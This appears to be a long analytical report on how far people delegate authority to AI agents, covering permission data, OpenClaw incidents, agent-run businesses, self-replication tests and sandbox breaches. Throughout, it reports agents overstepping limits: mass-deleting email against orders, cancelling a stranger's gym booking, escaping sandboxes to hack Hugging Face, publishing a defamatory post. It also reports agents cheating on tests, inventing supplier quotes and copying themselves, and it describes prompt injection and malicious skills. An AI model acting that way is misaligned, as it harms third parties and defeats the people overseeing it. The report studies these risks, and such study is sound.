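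About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This is some of the most direct evidence that boldness depends on the setting as well as the person, so a programmer who delegates carefully at a bank may be careless at home. Most respondents also named limits unrelated to reading prompts. Around 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom Salerno and colleagues reached through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

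The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files, which record what users allow the agent to do, that developers had left in public code repositories. In 22.2% of the files, the user had let the agent delete files without asking. In 19.7%, the user had let it send changes to a shared repository, where other people may use the code. In 14.5%, the user had allowed any program written in Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding the agent to do something.

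Developers normally keep these files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless people. Broad permissions still appear to be common in Anthropic's own data. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly any command. Even a very broad rule may be harmless if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds nothing valuable, but a settings file does not show whether the computer held the owner's passwords. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permissions in a sandbox.

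This matters for the delegation check because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on restricted access, not on people approving every action. The tester experiment supports their doubts about approval. But delegators have to make some effort to restrict access, and the settings files suggest that many use that effort to widen permissions instead.

### Data from other vendors

OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, mainly measure how many people use it. Ong, Tambe and Chatterji (2026) found that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex after August 2025 rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among users in organisations. Growth on that scale usually starts from a small base, and the figures do not show what permissions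 the new users gave the agent. But more users means more independent delegators, which raises the risk described by the unilateralist's curse.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that on 29 June 2026, 81% of its heaviest users had their agent start other agents to share the work, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. Delegating to several agents at once makes it harder to follow what each one is doing, though it doesn't necessarily give them wider access.

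Public code repositories provide a check that does not depend on a vendor's private logs. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes proposed by agents and accepted by projects in May and June 2026. No human had reviewed 44.3% of them on GitHub, where the projects kept their code. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The sample is small. The 44.3% figure also probably overstates how much code nobody had read, because the person who started the agent may have read the change on their own computer first.

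### What companies allow

Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that the organisation had moved beyond trials to wider use in at least one part of the business. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Use within any one department is still limited. A summary in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts it at 12% of respondents for IT, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

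This is some evidence against the view that established institutions hold back while small firms rush ahead. But the survey's smaller group combines organisations of every size below $1 billion, so its average could hide a few very bold startups. Wide use also doesn't imply wide authority, since a company can run agents in every department without letting any of them make a payment.

The closest evidence on the limits themselves is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents already in use. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with deployed agents, and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. One instruction in Claude Code also sets off roughly ten actions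 on average, though the studies may count steps differently. But at the extreme, a Claude Code user can set off more than a hundred actions with one instruction, while most of these business agents would have had to stop for a human much earlier.

The practitioners restricted their agents on purpose, and reliability was their biggest problem. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that businesses will not give error-prone systems much freedom. It also suggests that the restrictions may not last, because a company that limits an agent for its mistakes has less reason to once they become rare. Pan and colleagues published in December 2025, and models have improved considerably since then.

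An organisation can also overrule its staff. Anthropic lets administrators choose one permission mode for everyone, or turn auto mode off. One customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Another, the payroll company Gusto, adopted it because engineers were so tired of constant permission requests that they were bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, but the Gusto case shows that employees of an established firm can fall into the same habits as hobbyists. Unlike Gusto's engineers, a person running an agent at home usually has no one else to notice the problem and change the settings.

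## Personal agents with accounts, money and open-ended goals

An individual can now set up an agent that works day and night. This requires a computer that stays on, paid access to an AI model and software that connects the model to the owner's accounts. The best-known software of this kind is OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. The owner sends requests through WhatsApp or another messaging app, and the agent carries them out on the owner's computer and online.

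### What each part adds

Suppose the owner asks the agent to find a flat to rent. OpenClaw has no AI model of its own, so it sends the request to one the owner has chosen, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another without going through a website.

OpenClaw turns the model's suggestions into actions by running a loop. It sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model can reply by selecting one, for instance to open a page of listings. OpenClaw runs the tool and sends back the result, and the loop repeats without any action from the owner until the model replies with an answer. When Willison (2026) asked his own copy of OpenClaw what tools it had, the list included editing files, running commands and controlling a web browser.

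Stored memory lets the agent pursue a goal for weeks. A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so OpenClaw saves notes, such as which landlords have replied, on the owner's computer and includes them in later requests. One file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality and rules. The default version gives the agent permission to update the file, so the agent's instructions can come to differ from what its owner wrote.

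Scheduled wake-ups start the loop at set times without a message from the owner, so the agent can check for new flats every hour of the night. Willison considers scheduling one of OpenClaw's two main attractions, along with control from a phone. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its assistant Cowork in February 2026, they ran only while the user's computer was awake and the app was open. Early OpenClaw users often avoided that kind of limit by running the agent on a dedicated small computer, such as a Mac mini.

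Owners can also install skills, which are add-on programs for particular services or tasks. Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that the agent chooses when to use a skill and how to combine several, so one mistaken permission can have effects the owner did not foresee.

Logins and money extend the agent's power beyond the owner's computer. It can write to landlords in the owner's name if it has an email password, and pay a deposit if it has access to a bank account. Payment is simpler still with a cryptocurrency wallet, because anyone who has the wallet's secret key can send the money, and no bank can stop or reverse the transfer.

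*Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, compares OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The two are about equal in most respects, though ChatGPT Agent is better with images and other media. The important differences are that OpenClaw has lasting memory and does not have to ask for approval. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's consent to send an email and refuses to make bank transfers, but an OpenClaw owner can let the agent do both unsupervised. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since products with similar capabilities can hold very different amounts of power. OpenClaw's power also depends heavily on its owner, who alone sets its limits, whereas OpenAI sets those of ChatGPT Agent.

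### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Hobbyists built such agents well before models were good enough to make them useful. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user entered a goal, and the program listed steps, attempted them and revised the list. It often repeated itself or lost track of the goal while the charges for using the model mounted. ChaosGPT, the agent that someone instructed to destroy humanity, was a modified version of AutoGPT.

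Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey set up to post on the social network X in 2024, showed that an AI system could attract money without being especially capable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year a stranger created a cryptocurrency based on a joke in its posts. The chatbot promoted the currency, and the coins people had sent to the chatbot's wallet were soon worth over a million dollars on paper. Ayrey kept control over what it posted and what happened to the money, so it was much less independent than its fame suggested.

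OpenClaw began as a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison used the project's change history to trace its names from Warelay on 24 November 2025, through Clawdbot and Moltbot, to OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. At about two months old, it had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors. A star is just a bookmark, so star counts measure interest, and the number of people who ran an agent every day was probably much smaller.

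In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. By then other developers had released alternatives. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, liked the idea but was wary of running OpenClaw itself. He singled out NanoClaw, which has a core of about 4,000 lines of code that one person can read and check, and which by default runs everything in containers that are isolated from the rest of the computer. With these alternatives available, people could still run such agents if OpenClaw were stopped, and cautious users have other options.

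Two security experts who spoke to Goldman in February expected large companies to hold back. Ben Seri of the security firm Zafran said that businesses would be much slower to adopt a system so hard to control. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University was glad that hobbyists had gone first, because everyone could learn from their failures before a company tried it. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating bold delegators, provided that they suffer most of the harm from their experiments. But hobbyists and company employees can be the same people. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw in use without their IT department's approval, presumably because employees had installed it themselves.

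### Mistakes at the owner's expense

Summer Yue is director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, so she was better prepared than most owners. In February 2026 she gave OpenClaw access to her email and asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting messages in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she sent it four messages from her phone, ranging from a request for an explanation to an order in capital letters. The agent kept going, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

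Yue blamed the way OpenClaw handles long conversations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older part with a shorter version. Yue said her large inbox triggered this, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026), she called it a rookie mistake and said that weeks of success with a small test inbox had made her overconfident. Another user pointed out that the single word "stop" would have halted the agent. PC Gamer cautions that the story might not be real.

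If Yue's account is accurate, it exposes a weakness in the staged trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. She tested the agent where little was at stake before trusting it with more, as they expect delegators to do. The trial did not reveal the fault, which appeared only at full scale. She had not thought of this difference between the test and the real task, and no deception was involved.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had a similar experience in late January that also affected other people. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that he began with a harmless task, a news digest that the agent emailed to him at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, as well as unwanted messages to other contacts. Connecting the agent to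 a channel that reached other people was enough to make it a nuisance to them, without any change to the model or the news digest.

### Mistakes at a stranger's expense

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to get him places in gym classes that filled up quickly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the incident to 30 April 2026, but it became widely known only when ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, reported it in August. The agent found that the gym's booking software accepted reservations far earlier than the rules allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked if the agent could move him to the top.

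The agent discovered that the software did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It tried this on the gym member at the head of the waiting list. The cancellation went through, so that member lost their place and Bird moved up to third. When Bird asked the agent to undo the change, it replied that it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that he had the agent draft an email warning the software provider about the flaw.

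The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, presented the case as an example of an agent doing what the user asked in a way the user had not explicitly approved. Bird's request made this more likely, since nobody can move up a waiting list without passing someone else. But the access he granted was not especially bold. He had authorised the agent to use his own gym bookings, a much narrower permission than a bank login, and a flaw in the gym's software gave it power over other people's bookings. If the software had checked who owned each reservation, the agent could not have interfered with other members' bookings.

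To test whether this was a one-off, the security company Aikido built an imitation gym website with the same two weaknesses and ran OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6 on it ten times, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes. The website displayed a one-week limit on advance bookings, but its server did not enforce the limit. The researchers never told the agent to exploit a flaw, but it bypassed the limit in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message, and cancelled another user's reservation in two runs.

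These results make Bird's account more credible and suggest that the more harmful action is less common. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, concludes from the gym case that agents will find and exploit any vulnerability. Two cancellations in ten runs don't support so strong a claim, but the same rate would produce many incidents if many people ran similar agents against similar software. Aikido tested only one version of OpenClaw on one imitation website, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. The researchers thought that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals.

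In February a different agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project had received so many poor contributions from AI that it required a human to show they understood any new code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how he rejected a small improvement from an agent called MJ Rathbun under this rule. The agent then looked up his past work and personal details and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The post presented invented details as fact, and the agent linked to it where the other maintainers would see it.

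The owner contacted Shambaugh anonymously six days later. Their statement is in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and write a blog about its work. The agent had its own accounts, including one on GitHub. The owner mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment from another programmer, the owner usually told it to reply without checking with them first. The owner said they had not ordered the post or read it before it was published.

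This owner's precautions protected only the owner. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The isolation would have prevented an accident like Yue's, but it didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote through its accounts.

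The attack did not get the code accepted, and the agent later published an apology. Shambaugh said he could handle a hostile blog post. He was more concerned about a future employer's AI system finding it and taking it at face value, and about what a similar agent might do to someone with a secret to hide.

### Separating autonomy from staging

The delegation check concerns what agents do when people leave them alone, so these cases are weaker evidence if a person was secretly directing the agent. If MJ Rathbun's owner ordered the attack, it was a person using a new tool for ordinary harassment. Willison pointed out that an OpenClaw agent might well write such a post unprompted, but that an owner could also easily tell it to.

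Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that its owner directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. In favour of autonomy, he noted that the agent had worked without a break for 59 hours and had researched and written its posts faster than a person could. It also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for someone trying to cause trouble. Against autonomy, he noted that the owner was anonymous, had released no full record of the agent's activity and could have invented the whole statement. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but he gave evidence on both sides.

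The agent's SOUL.md file, which the owner also released, describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down, but no order to harm anyone. The owner said they did not know when some of these lines had appeared, so the agent may have added them itself. In that case, the owner had delegated even the choice of instructions. Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the owner wrote some of the file, the agent altered it, and the owner was too curious about the result to switch the agent off.

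Bird's story has weaknesses too. He published it in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post that has since disappeared from the website of Affinda, an AI company that benefits from stories about how capable agents are. Press reports disagree on whether the agent could book weeks or months ahead. Aikido's test shows only that the agent could have done what Bird described.

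Staging was much more common on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post and talk to each other. Its agents discussed consciousness and how to speak in private, and Karpathy called it one of the most incredible things he had recently seen. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database open to the public, and *Hacking Moltbook*, their report, says that about 17,000 people owned the agents, or one person for every 88 agents. A simple script could register millions of accounts. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

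The figure of 88 is an average, and a few people may have used scripts to create most of the accounts. It shows that Moltbook exaggerated its size but gives little evidence of who wrote the posts, because one owner could run many agents unsupervised. According to Shambaugh, a Tsinghua University study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity, although he could not tell whether this meant people wrote the posts themselves or instructed their agents to write them. 404 Media also found a lot of obviously human activity on the site.

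Even the posts that did come from AI are weak evidence of independent aims. Willison told the New York Times that most of them were "complete slop", in which bots acted out the science fiction in their training data. He still saw Moltbook as a sign that agents had become much more powerful in a few months and that people wanted them. One bot, for example, described building a way to control an Android phone at its owner's request. Practical posts like this are better evidence of an agent's power than discussions of machine consciousness.

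### What the agents accomplished

These agents accomplished little relative to the freedom their owners allowed them. Bird gained one place on a waiting list. MJ Rathbun is best known for an insult and an apology. Boyd got his morning news, then hundreds of unwanted messages. Truth Terminal's wealth came through people who found it entertaining. None of these agents is known to have gained lasting control over anything that its owner or an admirer had not given it.

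These cases are a biased sample because routine tasks, such as booking a restaurant, do not make the news when they go well. Trend Micro reports that people use OpenClaw to fix software, monitor their health data, run smart home devices and negotiate purchases with car dealers, and that some trust it with financial decisions. Estimating fairly what personal agents accomplish would require records of these uneventful tasks. The bias also affects judgements of danger, since a mishap rate cannot be calculated from four mishaps without knowing how many agents were in use.

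The most serious agent incidents of 2026 did not come from hobbyists. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported the gym case alongside disclosures it considered far more ominous. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents run by OpenAI, which had a large safety staff, vastly more computing power than any private owner, and a newer model. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the boldest private users set the upper limit of AI power. But the gym case shows that an agent with an older model and one person's gym account could exploit a real flaw, and its owner had no security team to notice.

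### When someone else takes over the agent

A delegator decides how much authority to grant but may lose control over who uses it. The best-known route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Models cannot reliably distinguish such text from their owner's instructions. An attacker can also publish a skill containing harmful code and wait for people to install it. Trend Micro found evidence of malicious skills in OpenClaw's public collection and of criminals discussing how to use them. A more basic weakness, described in Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy*, is that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys unencrypted, so any other program on the same computer could read them.

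The damage from each of these depends on what access the owner has given the agent. An attacker who takes over an agent that can only read a calendar learns the owner's schedule. If the agent has an email login and a crypto wallet, the attacker can impersonate the owner and take the money. Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that these risks exist for every agent and that OpenClaw magnifies them by letting users grant any permission they like. Memory adds to the risk because months of stored notes may contain details the owner has forgotten sharing.

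One flaw can also expose many owners at once. A missing security setting left Moltbook's database open, with the access keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and over 4,000 private conversations, some of which included keys for paid OpenAI accounts. Anyone who found the database could have taken over any agent's Moltbook account, or rewritten posts to plant instructions that thousands of agents would later read. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. After Wiz reported the flaw on 31 January, the site's team closed the last gap in just under three hours.

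The leaked keys gave access to Moltbook accounts, not to the owners' computers, so the leak alone would not have let anyone empty a wallet. Planted instructions might have allowed someone to do that, but only through agents whose owners had connected a wallet and let them read strangers' posts.

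## Whether an agent's reach ends with its owner's resources

Most private owners have few resources to give an agent. If someone gives an agent $500, a laptop and an email account, the boldest thing they can do is let it use all three unsupervised. On this view, careless hobbyists are not very dangerous, because an agent with a poor owner has little power, while owners with enough money or authority to do serious damage also have more to lose. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require hobbyists to be prudent.

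An agent's reach is everything it can affect, whether or not its delegator granted access. The argument assumes that this reach is limited to what the owner could have given the agent. The gym agent was an exception, since it used a login meant for its owner's bookings to cancel a stranger's reservation. An agent might extend its reach by earning money, getting people to help, using free services or taking what belongs to others.

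### How long $500 lasts

An agent costs money to run, mainly for the AI model and the computers it uses. Suppose the owner gives it a sum m and nothing more. It costs c a day and earns r a day. If r is below c, the money lasts

m / (c − r) days

With $500, a daily cost of $20 and a daily income of $5, the agent loses $15 a day and lasts about 33 days. If r exceeds c, it can keep running without its owner's money and save the difference. If a copy of the agent needs a starting sum k, the original saves that much in

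k / (r − c) days

With the same cost and an income of $25, the agent saves $5 a day, so it can give a second agent $500 after 100 days. These are the results for other incomes:

| Daily income | Outcome with $500 and a daily cost of $20 |
|---|---|
| $0 | Runs out after 25 days |
| $5 | Runs out after 33 days |
| $15 | Runs out after 100 days |
| $20 | Keeps running but saves nothing |
| $21 | Saves $500 in 500 days |
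| $25 | Saves $500 in 100 days |
| $40 | Saves $500 in 25 days |

If an agent earns less than it costs to run, its owner's wealth limits how long it can keep running, and twice the money buys twice the time. Once it earns more than it costs, the owner's wealth hardly matters. If every copy also earned $25 a day and saved for a copy of its own, there would be eight agents after 300 days and over a thousand after 1,000 days. But the copies would probably compete for the same customers. If those customers spent $200 a day in total, they could support only ten agents at $20 a day each.

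The formulas also treat income as steady. An agent with $500 can run for only 25 days without a sale, so it might fail even if its average income would cover its costs. But an owner can choose to pay the shortfall. At $15 a day, this comes to about $450 a month, which some hobbyists would pay for a project they enjoyed.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a similar pair of loops. An agent would earn money online, receive it in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and pay for its own model and computing. It would then use any surplus to start new agents that could do the same. The paper cites a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is about $29 a day, which would cover a daily cost of $20. But one week's earnings do not show that the income would last, and the platform that paid for the posts could stop paying.

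### Earning in a simulated shop

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, founders of the AI safety company Andon Labs, introduced a test in *Vending-Bench* (2025) of how well an AI agent can earn money by running a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the agent has to keep making sensible decisions for a long time. Its performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. Backlund and Petersson note that people could use an agent's ability to acquire and manage money for good or ill.

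A second version lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 began with $500 and finished with just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Opus 4.6 gained about $20 a day. A real agent that made that much after paying for its model could fund another agent with $500 about every 24 days. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times as much as Opus 4.6.

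Newer models have earned more, partly by cheating. In 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines and email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. The model also broke 11 price truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. It noted that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

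In a real market, some of that money would have come from people the model had misled or owed a refund. A high earnings score may therefore partly reflect a willingness to take money unfairly. It's also unclear whether a model would behave this way if it knew real people would lose money.

Other researchers have since built simulations of larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including RetailBench, which covers a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs up to four online stores with a shared warehouse. Most score the agent mainly on how much money it makes. *AutoVend* points out that a final total is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed, so its own test also tracks how performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

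### Earning from real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office chat system. Andon Labs gave it unusual help by acting as its wholesaler and restocking the shelves. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

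By December 2025 Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools and opened more machines, including in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), partly because the agent now had to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic still did not let the agent make payments, so a human had to approve every purchase, and staff often had to rescue it from bad deals. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine to test, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

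Andon Labs also installed machines at other technology companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales, not profit, of over $14,000 for seven machines.

Andon Labs took a much larger risk in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before the company told Luna to look up its rules.

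In September a reporter for the local news site SFGATE, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that Luna had $60,000 left and that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. Luna had therefore used up about $250 a day, and at that rate the remaining money would last about eight months. It may last longer, because the early spending included one-time purchases of furniture and decoration.

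A hobbyist's agent might not lose money as Luna did, because a shop is expensive to run. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. An agent that writes articles or software has no rent to pay. Still, Claude Opus 4.6, from the same generation of models, made a healthy profit in the simulation, so simulated customers and suppliers seem to be a poor substitute for real ones. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the agent in charge ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026).

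More evidence may come from private owners. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business to agents with access to email, a phone and banking. Anthropic had written after the first office trial that an AI that could improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life," but none of these shops has come close to producing one.

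### Getting people to help

An agent with money can get physical work done without a robot by hiring people. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates by phone and chose two employees for the store. It also found painters online, gave them instructions and paid them when they had finished.

Luna still relied heavily on its owner's legal standing and judgement. Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the staff and reviews decisions such as dismissals. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. A hobbyist's agent would need its owner or someone else to do the same things.

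Some people help an agent without expecting anything in return. Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin, which would cover costs of $20 a day for almost seven years. A single donor can therefore keep an agent running regardless of its owner's savings. But Truth Terminal was famous, and most hobbyists' agents will never attract such a donor.

The shop experiments provide more evidence of people persuading agents than of the reverse. Besides the discounts and the free stock, Claudius offered a job guarding the fridge to an employee who had reported shoplifting, at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It gave up the idea when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic suspects that much of this weakness comes from training the models to be helpful, which made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. Opus 5's treatment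 of its simulated suppliers suggests that newer models may be harder to exploit and more willing to exploit others.

### Services that cost nothing

An agent can also keep running by spending less. If free services cut its daily cost from $20 to $4, a daily income of $5 would be enough, and the agent that would have run out of money after 33 days could continue indefinitely. An owner who already has a powerful computer can save a similar amount by running the model at home.

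Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, set out to publish software on a public registry. The model needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it and used that address to register.

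The model could not get the money to pay for a phone number, but this only delayed it. A lack of money is therefore a weaker barrier than the formulas suggest when someone offers what the agent needs for free. It remains a stronger barrier to getting computing power, because running a large model is expensive and providers limit how much they give away.

### Copying itself to other machines

An agent that runs on one computer stops when its owner turns the computer off or stops paying for the model. If the agent could copy itself to other people's machines, neither would be enough to stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a benchmark, RepliBench, that tests the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power without human help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that AI models are improving at several of these skills, but only in controlled, simplified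 environments.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI results that rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously. The absence of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about models that might escape on their own initiative, but less reassuring about bold delegators, because an owner can tell an agent to copy itself.

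The same paper describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different weakness to get into each one. The paper warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents. If the copies ran on other people's computers, they would cost the owner nothing and would no longer be limited by whether they could fund themselves.

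Four machines in an experiment are still very different from the internet. A stranger's computer may have no weakness that the agent can exploit, or may be too slow to run the model, and its owner may notice the intrusion. Computer worms have spread without AI for decades, but a worm is usually a small program, while a copy of an agent has to include a large model or have a way to reach one.

An agent might also copy itself without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must keep an AI service running smoothly while an automated process regularly shuts parts of it down to save resources. Extra copies would help, so an owner who asked for a reliable service might get self-replication without having considered it.

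### What OpenAI's agents took

The clearest evidence that agents can take what nobody granted them comes from AI laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these restrictions, set up a message board and began to share work.

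The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. One agent broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Others then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

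The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. They also obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. Then they returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The agents did not improve their scores. Most already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

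OpenAI had given these agents a great deal of computing power. The agents mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face used an enormous amount of reasoning, and they combined the resources of many separate tests by sharing their discoveries. A hobbyist with $500 could hardly pay for that much computing power. But OpenAI had not given the agents the other things they used in the attack, including internet access and working credentials.

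The agents also influenced each other. When one hesitated because its task did not include harming a real company's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Private owners' agents could be influenced in the same way wherever they exchange messages with strangers' agents, as they did on Moltbook.

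An agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, almost eight weeks before a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to discover the attack. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Independent researchers have examined only part of this period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier weeks depends largely on OpenAI.

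### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, at three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find secret information by attacking fictional companies and had told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment.

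| Model | How far it got | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Kept attacking |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then credentials and further access at a security company | Decided it was still in a simulation |
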